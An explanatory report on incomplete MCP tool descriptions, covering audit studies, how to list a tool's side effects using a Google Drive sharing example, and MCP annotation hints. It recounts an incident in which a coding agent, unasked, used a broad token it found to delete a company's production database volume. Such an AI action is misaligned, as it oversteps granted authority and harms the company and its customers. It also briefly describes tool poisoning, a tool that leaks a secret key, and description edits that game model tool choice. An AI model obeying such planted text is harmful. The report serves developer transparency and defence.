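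The documentation covered every function on 5,303 servers (52%) and between 80% and 100% of the functions on another 3,544 (35%). It covered 40% to 80% on 1,079 servers, which Li and colleagues call a "partial match", and less than 40% on 314, which they call a "rare match". They treat these last two groups, 13.6% of the servers, as substantial mismatches.

Researchers examined three servers more closely and found functions that their documentation did not disclose. The documentation for `longport-mcp` describes access to a financial company's API but omits the functions that submit and cancel orders. The documentation for `zerops-mcp` describes read-only access to GitHub, but the server includes a function that changes user information. `mcpx-py`, a framework for building MCP software, contains an undocumented function that can terminate any process on the machine, along with all the processes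 it started.

Li and colleagues' 13.6% is a share of servers, while the corrected 13% from Shi and colleagues is a share of individual tools, so the closeness is a coincidence and the first figure doesn't confirm the second. When Shi and colleagues counted servers, they got 35%, because they included any server with at least one faulty tool.

The studies also compared different texts. A README might leave out trading even though the `submit_order` tool's own description says it places an order. MCPDiff would report a gap in the README, while DCIChecker might find nothing wrong with the tool's description. Which text matters more depends on what the user sees before deciding. Someone who connects the server after reading its project page has only the README, while someone who approves a single tool may see that tool's description.

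Li and colleagues were looking for concealed behaviour, so they ignored functions that the documentation lists but the code lacks, which are the largest group in Shi and colleagues' results. But MCPDiff can also include code that no tool ever reaches. The function that terminates processes is dangerous only if a server offers it to a model or an attacker finds another way to run it. Li and colleagues also don't report checking their results against human judgement, so their figure can't be corrected in the same way.

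The data suggest that users can't take a server's popularity as a sign that its documentation covers everything it does. Among servers with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, where users can star projects they like, 13.6% had a partial or rare match, compared with 24% (21 of 86) of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. None of the 19 most popular servers was a rare match, but five were partial matches. The most popular groups contain few servers, and large projects may have more functions than anyone would list in a README.

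### Why descriptions fall short

Neither study can show why a description is incomplete, because the code doesn't record what the developer was thinking. There are at least four possible causes, and several may apply to the same tool.

**Stale text** was accurate when the developer wrote it, but the code has changed since. A tool's behaviour can change without any sign in its published definition. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), one release of the database server DBHub let a call change data in read-only mode, and a later release rejected the same call. That update made the tool safer, but an update that made it less safe would be just as hard to notice, including for someone who had already approved the tool.

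**Omission** means the developer never wrote the information down. The usual Python software for building MCP servers makes this more likely. If the developer doesn't supply a description, the software uses the function's docstring, a note at the top of the function written for other programmers. Those programmers can see in the code below if the function makes a network request, so there is little reason to mention it in the note, but the user receives only the note. If there is no docstring either, the description is blank. Shi and colleagues think this may explain many blank descriptions.

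Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, call the general habit "code-first, description-last". They surveyed 10,831 servers and recorded 773 instances of side effects missing from descriptions and 931 of undeclared behaviour. These counts are only a rough guide because a small model, gpt-4o-mini, did the classification.

Developers can also follow the usual advice and still leave out side effects. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources to identify six components of a good description: the tool's purpose, guidance on when to use it, its limitations, its parameters, enough length to be complete, and examples. Side effects aren't among them. A developer could write a calendar tool description that does well on all six without mentioning the tool's effects on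 guests.

Wang and colleagues also tested how descriptions affect which tools a model chooses. They gave ten servers better or worse descriptions without changing what the code did, and sent 100 requests to each. Describing the tool's function well raised its selection rate by 11.6 percentage points, while complete information raised it by 5.9. A developer who wants more calls therefore has the most to gain from describing what the tool can do, which may help explain why overclaiming is so common. The result also gives developers some reassurance that adding information won't reduce calls. However, "complete information" included parameters and return values as well as side effects, so the experiment doesn't show what disclosing side effects alone would do.

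A **vague** description can be true but useless for deciding whether to grant access. One real tool is described as "Process some data." Its code only inserts a number and a name into a fixed sentence, but the same description would fit a tool that deleted or sold the data. Hasan and colleagues found that 56% of 856 tools failed to state their purpose clearly. Their sample included servers maintained by companies such as GitHub and PayPal, and they found problems in both official and volunteer-run servers.

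That 56% reflects a fairly strict standard. Three models scored each description from one to five for clarity of purpose, and an average below three counted as a failure. Airbnb's search tool failed with scores of three, two and three, though a person might well have understood what it was for. Shi and colleagues' count, by contrast, is probably too low, because DCIChecker was weakest at detecting vague descriptions and caught only 26 of the 40 artificial ones.

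**Deceit** means that the developer knows about the effect and hides it. The most likely example is a tool described as "Echo a message as a tool", which returns the user's message but adds a secret key from the computer's environment. Careless documentation is unlikely to explain this, although the code could be left over from debugging or a demonstration of an attack. Shi and colleagues avoid accusing individual developers, and the same caution applies to the order tool. Its developer may have planned the confirmation prompt and written the description, but never added the code.

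The mismatch rates therefore don't measure how many tools are malicious. They also miss some malicious tools, because a description can match its tool's code and still contain instructions planted to steer the model, an attack called tool poisoning.

A tool will do the same thing whether its developer left an effect out of the description by mistake or on purpose, but the reason matters to whoever tries to fix the problem. An honest developer who forgot an effect will probably add it when someone points it out, while a dishonest one will write whatever gets the tool approved. Partly for this reason, Shi and colleagues want catalogues to check descriptions against code before publishing a tool.

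### What the code leaves out

Neither study measured harm. Some of the flagged tools may have no users, and *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) notes that most published servers can't simply be launched and used. The rates describe published code, and the rates among tools people actually use could be higher or lower.

There is also evidence that a mismatch often does no damage when an agent encounters it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, then built 49 tasks, each around one inconsistency, and had three models attempt each task with the original skill and with a repaired version. Repairs raised the average score by 0.136 for one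 model and by 0.085 and 0.023 for the others. The model that gained least, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recovered in 56% of the runs where it encountered the faulty material. Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of inconsistencies is a poor guide to risk.

That is a fair warning against treating all 2,200 tools as dangerous, but it matters less for consent. Fan and colleagues measured whether the agent completed its task, so a file search that left the folder open to everyone would still count as a success. They also mostly left out undocumented capabilities as "typically benign", although users would most need to know about these before granting access. *SkillConsist* (2026), a similar study of 633 skills, includes them.

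A more serious limitation is that both code comparisons stop where the request leaves the server. As *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out, reading source code can't reveal behaviour that appears only when someone uses a live system. The PDF converter's code shows the upload, but not how long the company keeps the file or who can read it. The trading tool's code shows the order going out, but not what the exchange does next.

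The calendar tool would probably pass both comparisons. Its code may contain only a request to delete the event, which matches its description, while the calendar service's own code, which neither study examined, sends the notices. Many global effects arise inside a service that the tool calls, and the 13% doesn't include them. A developer has to study the service as well as the tool to find them.

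## Listing a tool's effects, including those beyond the object it names

An effect list is the developer's written record of a tool's side effects. The tool's description, labels, catalogue entry and permission prompt each have room for only part of the list, but they should agree with each other if the developer bases them all on it. It makes sense for the developer to write the list because they have the code, though a reviewer with access to the source could also write it.

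### Starting from the code

The developer starts with the function that runs when a model calls the tool and traces it through their own code. They mark every point where something leaves the program or remains after it ends, such as a request to another service, a change to a file, or a log entry. They also need to check what outside libraries do, which Shi and colleagues' detector didn't attempt.

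A hypothetical tool called `share_folder` is described as "Adds a reader to a folder". Its inputs are a folder and an email address. Its code sends Google Drive one request to give that address the role of "reader" on that folder, then returns a confirmation. The code contains nothing about emails, the files in the folder, or anyone other than the new reader. Someone tracing the code would find only one effect, because Drive carries out the others.

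The developer therefore has to read the documentation of every service the tool calls. The page about the method is rarely enough. For `share_folder`, they also need the pages on how folders pass on access and what happens when a folder is shared with a group. They should look up every optional setting their code leaves out, since the service will apply the default.

They should then run the tool on a test account, with a second account as the recipient, and check both accounts afterwards. A test can reveal an effect that the documentation omits, but it covers only the case tested. Even if no email arrives, the tool might still send one to a different kind of recipient.

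### Eight questions to ask

The code and the documentation give the developer the material, and the questions below help them notice what they would otherwise take for granted.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What changes? | Files, records, settings and permissions, including anything inside the named object |
| Who else does it affect? | People who share the object, receive it or depend on it |
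| What does it send out? | Messages, and data that goes to another company |
| What does it cost? | Charges, used-up allowances, and fees for reversing the action |
| What does it trigger? | Automations and scheduled jobs that react to the change |
| How long does it last? | Expiry dates, delays, and effects on things that don't exist yet |
| Can the user undo it? | The method, the time limit, and anything that remains afterwards |
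| What else does the credential permit? | Everything the agent could do with the same access |

Asking the first four questions would reveal most of the state changes, data leaks and excessive resource use that Shi and colleagues counted. The other questions are mostly about what happens after the call or outside it.

The developer needs to state whether each effect can be undone. A user who deletes a calendar event by mistake can create it again, but can't unsend the cancellation notices sent to the guests. If the developer labels the whole tool "reversible", the label will be accurate only for the event.

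Unlike the other questions, the one about the credential concerns what the agent could do, whether or not this tool ever does it. A token that lets an agent add a reader to a folder may also let it delete the folder. The developer should list such powers, because the user grants all of them along with the tool, but should list them separately so that nobody mistakes "could delete folders" for "deletes folders".

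For every effect, the developer also notes whether it is local or global, whether it always happens or depends on some condition, and how they know. A note such as "Drive reference page, 3 November" lets someone check later whether the page has changed.

### Where to stop, and what to do about unknowns

A tool's effects can lead to further effects. A guest who receives a cancellation notice might cancel a hotel room, and the hotel might then sell the room to somebody else. No developer can list all of these effects, and no user would want to read such a list.

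It is sensible to end the list where another person makes a new decision. The list should include the notice but not the hotel cancellation, because the guest chose to cancel the room. It should also include automatic reactions by other software. If deleting the event releases a meeting room and the booking system immediately gives it to the next team on a waiting list, both steps belong on the list, since nobody made a decision after the call.

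The developer may also have to stop listing effects because they can't find out what happens next. A company might have connected its own automations to its Drive account, and a developer writing for thousands of companies can't inspect them all. The list should then include an entry for unknown effects, because users can't tell a blank from "no effect".

A good entry states what the developer doesn't know, the worst outcome they have reason to expect, and who could find out. For the `bookSlot` tool, it might read: "The site's booking system may charge a deposit. This depends on the site's settings, which the site owner can check." An entry such as "may have other effects" isn't useful because it would be true of any tool.

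Developers should list an unknown effect only when they have a specific reason to suspect it, such as an optional charge in the service's documentation or code that passes data to a system they can't see into. Otherwise, the list could fill up with every conceivable harm.

### One folder, 340 files and 60 readers

Suppose the user's folder holds 340 files, counting those in subfolders, and the email address belongs to a group of 60 people. The user names one folder and one address, and Drive adds one permission. But each member of the group may now be able to open each of the files:

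340 × 60 = 20,400

That is the number of file-and-reader pairs the call could create. Drive's current rules make it a maximum.

According to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*, anyone with access to a folder has at least the same access to everything below it. The exception is a subfolder set to "limited access", which can be opened only by people added to it directly and by its owner or, in a shared drive, the drive's managers. If 40 of the 340 files are in such a subfolder, the maximum falls to 18,000 new pairs (300 × 60). If ten members of the group could already read everything else, the call creates only 15,000 (300 × 50).

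Individual files can also have limited access, though users can't apply the setting to a file themselves. According to Google's *Migration update on restricted access items* (2026), Drive automatically converted items that had an older kind of restriction, without changing who could see them. A developer can't assume that every file in a folder follows the same rule.

When a user has limited access to a subfolder, people with access to the parent folder can't open the subfolder, but they still see it greyed out. Its name alone could reveal a good deal, for example if it is called "Redundancies, March".

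According to Google, people who join the group later can immediately open anything already shared with it if they have the link, although those items won't appear in their "Shared with me" list. A 61st member can therefore add as many as 340 pairs without anyone calling the tool again. Whoever manages the group decides who can read the folder, and that may not be the user.

The set of shared files can also change. According to Google's sharing guide, Drive applies a folder's permissions to everything in it, and reapplies them whenever someone changes the permissions or moves an item. A user who adds a payslip to the folder six months later gives the whole group access to it, and may have forgotten that the group can see the folder.

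Drive also sends a notification email by default when someone shares with a person or group, according to Google's *Method* page for creating permissions. Writing that `share_folder` "may" send one would be too weak, because it will try to unless its code turns the email off. The email may not be delivered, however, since notices to a group bounce if the group restricts who can email it, according to the University of Michigan's *Google* help page.

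The user can undo the share by removing the group from the folder, which ends the access people had through the group. That doesn't recall the email or any copies people have made. The user also can't exempt one file while keeping the share, because Drive now rejects requests to remove inherited access from a single item. They would have to move the file elsewhere or put it in a subfolder with limited access.

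This rule is fairly new. In February 2025, Google announced that it would enforce the new model for everyone a year later (Google, 2025). Google's *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025) set 22 September as the date when Drive would stop allowing restrictions on single items in a shared folder. Yet in April 2026 the Chinese edition of Google's sharing guide, *共用檔案、資料夾和雲端硬碟*, still told developers they could remove inherited access from items in "My Drive", a user's own storage area. Anyone who relied on that page would have listed a remedy that no longer worked.

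Sharing the folder costs the user nothing. Google plans to charge for heavy use of its Workspace interfaces after giving 90 days' notice, but the developer would pay.

The resulting list might look like this:

| Effect | Reach | When | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the group to the folder's list of readers | Local | Always | Yes, by removing the group |
| Lets 60 people open up to 340 files | Global | Always, except for limited-access items | Yes, but copies remain |
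| Shows the group the names of limited subfolders | Global | If a user has set the limit | Yes, but people may remember them |
| Emails the group | Global | By default; may bounce | No |
| Gives access to people who join the group later | Global | Until someone removes the group | Yes, but copies remain |
| Gives the group access to files added later | Global | Until someone removes the group | Yes, but copies remain |
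| Sets off the company's own automations | Unknown | If it has any that react to sharing; its administrator can check | Unknown |

The credential needs its own entry. Drive accepts the request with either of two scopes, one of which covers the user's entire Drive. With that scope, an agent could use the same method to make the folder public or let someone else edit it. It could also transfer ownership of a file, which makes the current owner an editor. Google requires the caller to set an extra parameter "as an acknowledgement of the side effect" when transferring ownership, but not when sharing 340 files at once.

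A developer could easily miss a folder's contents when listing a tool's effects. For example, according to OpenWork's *Share a Google Drive file with a person or the organization*, the tool creates a permission "for one file". But Drive treats a folder as a type of file, with the same kind of ID. Unless OpenWork's code checks for this, a model could supply a folder's ID and share everything inside.

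### One volume and its backups

Most of `share_folder`'s effects come from the service's rules. The credential and the backups mattered more when a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, described it about thirty hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave the account of PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

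The two accounts agree on the main events. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found a Railway access token in a file and used it to send Railway one command, `volumeDelete`, whose only input was the ID of a volume (a unit of storage). Crane adds that the agent was working on PocketOS's staging system, a copy for testing, when it hit a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

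Nobody had approved `volumeDelete` as a tool either, so the user hadn't trusted a bad tool description. The incident is still a good test of the questions above, because the command looked local but had wider effects.

Railway deleted the volume immediately, and the customer could not undo it. If the customer had deleted it in Railway's web dashboard, they could have undone the deletion within 48 hours. The command also affected the backups. Crane believed they were gone and restored the database from a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable", that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that it had recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Early reports of a permanent loss were wrong, but for more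 than a day the company had neither its database nor a recent backup.

The effects also reached PocketOS's clients and their customers. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS's payment processor was still billing some newer clients whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* correctly warned that this command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", but it didn't mention backups. To learn what would happen to them, a developer had to find Railway's *Backups* page, where a list of caveats at the end includes "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and work out that deleting a volume counted as wiping it.

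Railway described the 48-hour recovery window on another page. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for help. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Someone who had read about the window but not this reply might have listed the command as reversible.

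Other providers describe more of these effects alongside the operation. DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes* says that deleting a volume is permanent and stops its charges, and warns that removing one from a running server can cause errors on that server.

The gap in Railway's documentation could also have misled tool developers. Glama's *volume_delete*, a catalogue entry for a third-party tool that deletes Railway volumes, recommends the tool for clearing storage "after backing up data" and names another tool, `volume_backup`, to use first. If `volume_backup` makes one of Railway's own volume backups, a user who followed this advice could have lost the backup along with the volume.

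PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach its service. Crane writes that nothing warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that the company would never have stored it had they known. He claims that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that this token had the widest access available.

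Abdelwahab appears to be right that narrower tokens existed, and one confined to staging should have kept the agent out of production. But these tokens limit where someone can act, and he doesn't describe one that allows only changes to domains, which is what PocketOS needed. An effect list for a tool that adds domains with PocketOS's token should have included the entry "The token can delete any volume in the account."

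Railway has since changed the command so that deletions through it also wait 48 hours, and it now delays deleting the backups too. The command is safer, but its effects have changed, so the developer of any tool that uses it has to update that tool's list of effects. In August, a Railway customer reported in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that every attempt to delete a volume seemed to succeed, yet the volume was still there. Railway replied that the deletion had worked and the volume would disappear when the 48 hours were up.

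### Requests that were supposed to change nothing

The agent at PocketOS bypassed a safeguard that existed only in the dashboard. Web developers had a similar problem in 2005 with a much simpler program.

Browsers and web servers communicate using HTTP, a protocol in which every request has a method. A browser normally uses GET to fetch a page and POST to submit something, such as an order. The current standard calls GET and a few other methods "safe", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) quotes the version in force at the time, under which GET "SHOULD NOT have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval". Under that version, users couldn't be held accountable for any side effects a server might still produce, because they hadn't requested them. This reasoning is close to the argument from consent.

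In spring 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by loading the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Following a link sends a GET request, which under HTTP's rules should only retrieve data. But some sites had made "delete this" an ordinary link, and the accelerator followed it like any other, including on pages that the user had logged in to see.

Freitag's *Potential Problems with Google Web Accelerator* quotes the software company 37signals as saying it found out when customers reported that their pages in Backpack, its online organiser, were "disappearing". eWeek reported that a few people complained of losing whole accounts. Backpack's "delete" links could have a confirmation question, but a script in the page produced it, and the accelerator requested the link without running the script. 37signals blocked the accelerator, and Google said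 it would work on a fix. According to Bicking's *Google at it again*, a later version of the accelerator made the problem worse.

Developers disagreed about who was to blame. Some blamed the sites for using GET for deletions. Willison pointed out that "SHOULD NOT" in an internet standard allows exceptions for valid reasons. Bicking, a programmer, thought Google should have designed its program for "The Web That We Have", where many sites ignored the rule.

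Both sides had a point, and the case shows that a wrong declaration can go unnoticed for years. A site that used GET for a link declared that following the link changed nothing, whether or not the developer had thought about it. Wrong declarations did little harm while people were clicking the links, because they could read the word "delete" and answer the confirmation question. Then a program began following links based on the declaration alone. Clients that skip a permission prompt because a developer has labelled a tool "read-only" rely on the declaration in the same way.

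A developer listing a tool's effects therefore has to find out what the service does when it receives a GET request, rather than assume that the request changes nothing.

They also have to trace the operation as an agent will perform it, since a person using the service's website may have protections that are missing when an agent acts for them. In Drive's sharing window, for instance, the user can untick a box to stop the notification email. A user who approves `share_folder` never sees that box, and the email goes out unless the developer has turned it off in the code.

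## Writing the description and setting the machine-readable labels

The effect list for `share_folder` has seven rows and an entry for its credential, which is more than a 500-character tool description can hold. The developer must choose which effects to include in the description and in what order. They must also set a few yes-or-no labels that client software uses without reading the description.

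### From the effect list to the description

The description starts with the tool's main action, because some readers will stop there. It then covers, in order, effects on other people, data that leaves the user's control, cost, and how long the effects last and whether the user can undo them. Defaults (what the tool does when nobody chooses otherwise) come last unless they cause one of the earlier effects.

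Most tools need only a short description. One sentence is enough for the calendar tool: "Deletes an event, emails every guest that it is cancelled, and releases the room." A booking tool that takes a deposit might need two: "Books a 30-minute consultation and charges a $20 deposit to the saved card. The deposit is refundable until the day before."

`share_folder` is harder. Its current description is "Adds a reader to a folder". A better one would be:

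> This tool lets a person or group read a Google Drive folder and everything in it, including files added later. If the address is a group, all current and future members get access. Google emails the address. Limited-access subfolders stay closed, but their names are visible. Removing the address from the folder undoes the sharing but does not recall the email or any copies. The share_file tool is for sharing a single file.

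That is about 400 characters. The new first sentence describes what the recipient will be able to do, whereas the old text described a change to a permission list. It also mentions files added later, because a user who checks the folder today and finds nothing private could otherwise think it is safe to share.

The second sentence is needed because "a reader" suggests one person, while a single address can give 60 people access. The sentence can't include the exact number because it differs from call to call.

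The wording "Google emails the address" identifies the sender. The developer could also add an input called `notify` to let users choose whether Google sends the email, as they can in Drive's own sharing window. The sentence would then end "unless `notify` is false".

Without the sentence about limited-access subfolders, "everything in it" would be false. The next two sentences separate what the user can undo from what they can't. The last sentence is mainly for the model, but it could also stop a user who only wanted to share one document from sharing the whole folder. It assumes the server also offers a tool for single files.

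The description leaves out some items on the list. It doesn't mention that sharing is free, because most people would expect that. The company's own automations matter only to users who have them, so they can go in a longer statement elsewhere. The credential's powers belong in the request for access because they apply to every tool that uses the same token.

The schema has a little more room, since Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests up to 150 characters for each input's description. The one for the email address could read, "Address of a person or a Google group. If it may be a group, tell the user that every member will get access." The model reads this as it fills in the address. The user may never see it, so it can repeat the main text's warning but shouldn't replace it.

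Filling in a tool's inputs can also be a side effect, because the server receives whatever the model enters. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from Microsoft, Huang (2025) compares two versions of a shopping tool. `get_dresses(size, price)` is harmless. `get_dresses(size, price, age, pregnant, location)` performs the same search, but an agent that knows the user well might supply all five inputs, and the site could use them to build a profile of someone who never gave their name. A developer who needs the extra inputs should explain why they are needed and what the site keeps.

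Developers should leave words such as "safely" and "securely" out of a tool's description unless they can point to the code that makes those words true. The description of the salary database tool, which said it ran any SQL "safely", would have been better without that word.

### What `finalizeCart` might do

A tool's name matters at least as much as its description, since a hurried user may read only the name. Huang gives the example of a shopping site with a tool called `finalizeCart`, which could either show the customer the final contents of the cart or buy them.

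Suppose the user only wanted to look, but the agent reads "finalize" as "show the final version" and calls the tool, and the site places the order. The agent's reading was reasonable, and the tool did what its developer intended. Huang calls this a "tri-party ambiguity" and asks whether the agent is responsible for misreading the name, or whether the site should have tested its names and descriptions with different browser agents, and perhaps in different languages. The site might also blame the agent. Huang leaves the question open and notes that it isn't really a security problem.

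Jones (2025), commenting on a W3C security group's review of WebMCP, expected that he, not the shop or the agent's supplier, would be "stuck with the bill" if an agent ordered goods with his credit card. He wanted a separate layer to test whether tools behave as described.

The site's developers should bear most of the responsibility for the function's name, because only they know what the function does and a single change on their site helps every agent that visits. An agent that sees two possible meanings, one of which would spend money, should still ask before choosing. The user is least responsible, having neither written the name nor picked the tool.

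A site can make its tools clear with names like `show_cart` and `place_order_and_pay`, both well within the 30 characters that Chrome recommends. If one function either displays the cart or places the order, depending on its inputs, splitting it in two is better than explaining the difference in the description. The developer can then show the names to someone who hasn't seen the code, ask what each tool will do, and revise any name that makes them hesitate.

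Names can also be too general. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 servers and found that the most common fault was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases. They attributed this to developers reusing the names of internal functions, such as `get_data`. A user with several servers connected can't tell from that name whose data the tool gets or where the data comes from.

### What studies of description quality measured

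Some evidence now exists on whether better descriptions help, but nearly all of it concerns models. Hasan and colleagues scored 856 tool descriptions and found at least one defect in 97.1% of them. The most common defects were unstated limitations (89.8%) and missing guidance on when to use the tool (89.3%). Official servers showed no statistically significant advantage over volunteers' servers. PayPal's own `create_invoice` scored low with the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link", which doesn't tell a user whether PayPal also sends the invoice to the customer.

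They then used GPT-4.1-mini to improve the descriptions of the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance and web search. Before rewriting them, they ran the tools by hand, including on requests that should fail, so that the limitations and examples in the descriptions came from real results. Four models attempted the tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, original text | Tasks completed, rewritten text | Average steps, original text | Average steps, rewritten text |
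|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in completed tasks was 5.85 percentage points, and the median rise in steps was 67.46%. Extra steps take more time and money, and some may be further calls for the user to approve. Results also varied by subject, with 13 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area improving and four getting worse.

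I would not rely heavily on the size of the gain. For three of the models, the scores with the original text came from the benchmark's own paper instead of a new run, and Hasan and colleagues had to use a different web search server, so part of the gain may not come from the descriptions. They ran only Qwen3-Next under both conditions. It can take in less text at once, so it received a shorter rewrite, without examples or explanations of the inputs. It was also the only model that took fewer steps, but one model isn't enough to show that the shorter text was the reason. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

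If the effects on other people won't fit in the description, a developer can cut the examples first. In a follow-up test, removing the examples made no statistically significant difference to performance.

Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, corrected one server's description in each group, and sent each group 100 requests. The model, gpt-4o-mini, picked the corrected server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The corrections documented side effects but also fixed all the other problems in the descriptions. A developer would presumably lose most of the advantage if competitors corrected their descriptions too.

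Neither study tested whether people understood the descriptions. Hasan and colleagues had three models score them, reasoning that models are the ones that use the text. Wang and colleagues considered readability as a criterion but left it out as "a standard for humans more than LLMs". A description could therefore get a perfect score in both studies and still confuse the person deciding whether to grant access.

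The closest evidence on people is still the Android study, in which participants often couldn't explain the permissions they read aloud from their own phones. A tool developer can run a small version in an afternoon by showing the `share_folder` description to five people outside the project and asking who will be able to open a file added next month and who will get an email. The developer can then rewrite any sentence that led to wrong answers.

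### One text for the model and the user, or two

If the model and the user need different information from a tool's description, developers could write one for each. The user's version could leave out the input formats and explain the consequences properly.

Developers compete to have models call their tools, which is a good reason to give users a separate statement that the model never reads. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025) tested a series of edits to tool descriptions and found that some drastically increased how often models used the tool. Any text that can increase a tool's use will attract advertising language. Developers have less to gain from embellishing the separate statement, because it can't affect which tool the model calls.

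Length can also be a problem. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) examined 399 pieces of user feedback about connecting MCP tools, and the first problem it lists is tools that fail because their descriptions are too long. Users also complained about prompts of around 11,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 40% of which were MCP instructions. Advice on length varies widely. Partee, head of engineering at Arcade.dev, sets a limit of 600 words, roughly seven times Chrome's 500 characters. Partee still recommends opening with a verb and then briefly telling the model what the tool does and when to use it, but doesn't mention the user.

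If the model and the user read separate descriptions of a tool, the two can differ. The model might choose `share_folder` based on one description while the user has approved another, and a developer who changes the code has to remember to update both. If the model's description omits the notification email, the model can't warn the user about it.

MCP also has no dependable place for the second text. Users do see a tool's display title, which has room for "Share a folder and everything in it". That title belongs on the tool itself, because the older title field among the annotations has been deprecated for display since the June 2025 revision, according to Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations*. For longer text, a developer can add a field under `_meta`, a part of the tool definition that accepts custom entries. But according to Model Context Protocol, off-the-shelf clients won't read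 keys they don't support, so this works almost only for companies that run both the server and the client.

For now, the shared description should include every important global effect, since the model will receive it there and the user has some chance of seeing it. A separate statement can explain those effects at greater length, but it shouldn't be the only place that mentions them.

### MCP's four hints

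MCP added machine-readable hints, called tool annotations, in its 26 March 2025 revision. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them in the July 2026 revision. Apart from the title, there are four annotations, each either true or false.

| Hint | What "true" means | If the developer leaves it out | What a client can decide | `share_folder` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Whether to skip confirmation | False |
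| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Whether to show a warning | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Whether to retry after a failure | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True | Whether to treat its results with suspicion | True |

The defaults are the most cautious values, so a client should treat a tool without hints as one that changes things, may destroy them, can't safely be run twice and reaches the outside world. Many servers leave the hints out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Even MCP's own "Everything" server, which shows developers how the protocol works, had hints on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, according to *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026).

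For `share_folder`, the first hint is easy to set because the tool changes who can read the folder. The last is fairly easy too, because Drive is an outside service and the new readers may be outside the company. "Outside" can mean beyond the user's machine or beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs, but both meanings give the same answer here.

Developers should leave `idempotentHint` false until they have tested what a second identical call does. A repeated call to `share_folder`, for example, might leave the permissions unchanged but send another email. Testing matters more under the July 2026 revision, which has clients reissue a request as a new one if the connection breaks before a result arrives. Earlier versions let them resume the old connection. If the first call has already gone through, the repeat could send a second email or, with a trading tool, place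 a second order.

Under Model Context Protocol's guidance, `destructiveHint` should be false for operations that only add. A tool that shares files adds access and deletes nothing, so false is accurate, even though a single call may expose thousands of files. A client that warns users only about destructive tools will show no warning for this tool.

It seems better to set the destructive hint truthfully and explain the exposure in the description. Marking the tool destructive as a precaution would get the user's attention, but the client might then warn that files could be deleted, which is the wrong risk. If developers apply the label to anything serious, it will also soon stop distinguishing destructive tools from other risky ones. Leaving the hint out avoids a false claim, but a client that follows the defaults will still treat the tool as destructive, and nobody can tell whether the developer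 omitted the hint deliberately or forgot it.

### What the hints can't express

A tool that adds a comment to a shared document changes something, deletes nothing, shouldn't run twice and reaches other people. Its four hints are identical to those of `share_folder`, so a client that relied on them alone would treat adding a comment the same way as sharing a folder of payslips.

The hints can't express whose data a call affects, how many people will see it, or what the call triggers in other software, such as giving a room to the next team on the waiting list. They don't cover money either, so a tool that charges a deposit is just "not read-only". They also don't show whether the user can undo the change. Moving a file to the trash and erasing it permanently could both count as destructive, even though the user can restore a file from the trash.

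A read-only tool can still reveal private information. The five-input version of `get_dresses` might change nothing in the user's account, so it could accurately carry `readOnlyHint: true` while passing on that the user is pregnant. Chrome for Developers describes a similar tool, `getFavoriteProducts`, which reveals information about a user just by returning a result. It advises sites to let another website use such a tool only if they would share the data with that website directly.

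Part of the loss comes from reducing a list of effects to four hints. StackOne, which provides ready-made actions for agents, has developers declare each action's effects with words such as "read", "write" and "delete", and derives the hints from them. If every effect is "read" or "search", the action is read-only. If any effect is "delete", it is destructive. `openWorldHint` is always true, because the actions call other companies' services. This sensibly keeps the labels consistent with the list, and developers can override the result. But under these rules `share_folder` would count as "write", the same as creating a support ticket. The scheme also depends on developers picking the right word. One of StackOne's examples, `run_query`, has the single effect "execute", although a database query might look up one record or delete them all.

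### WebMCP's hints

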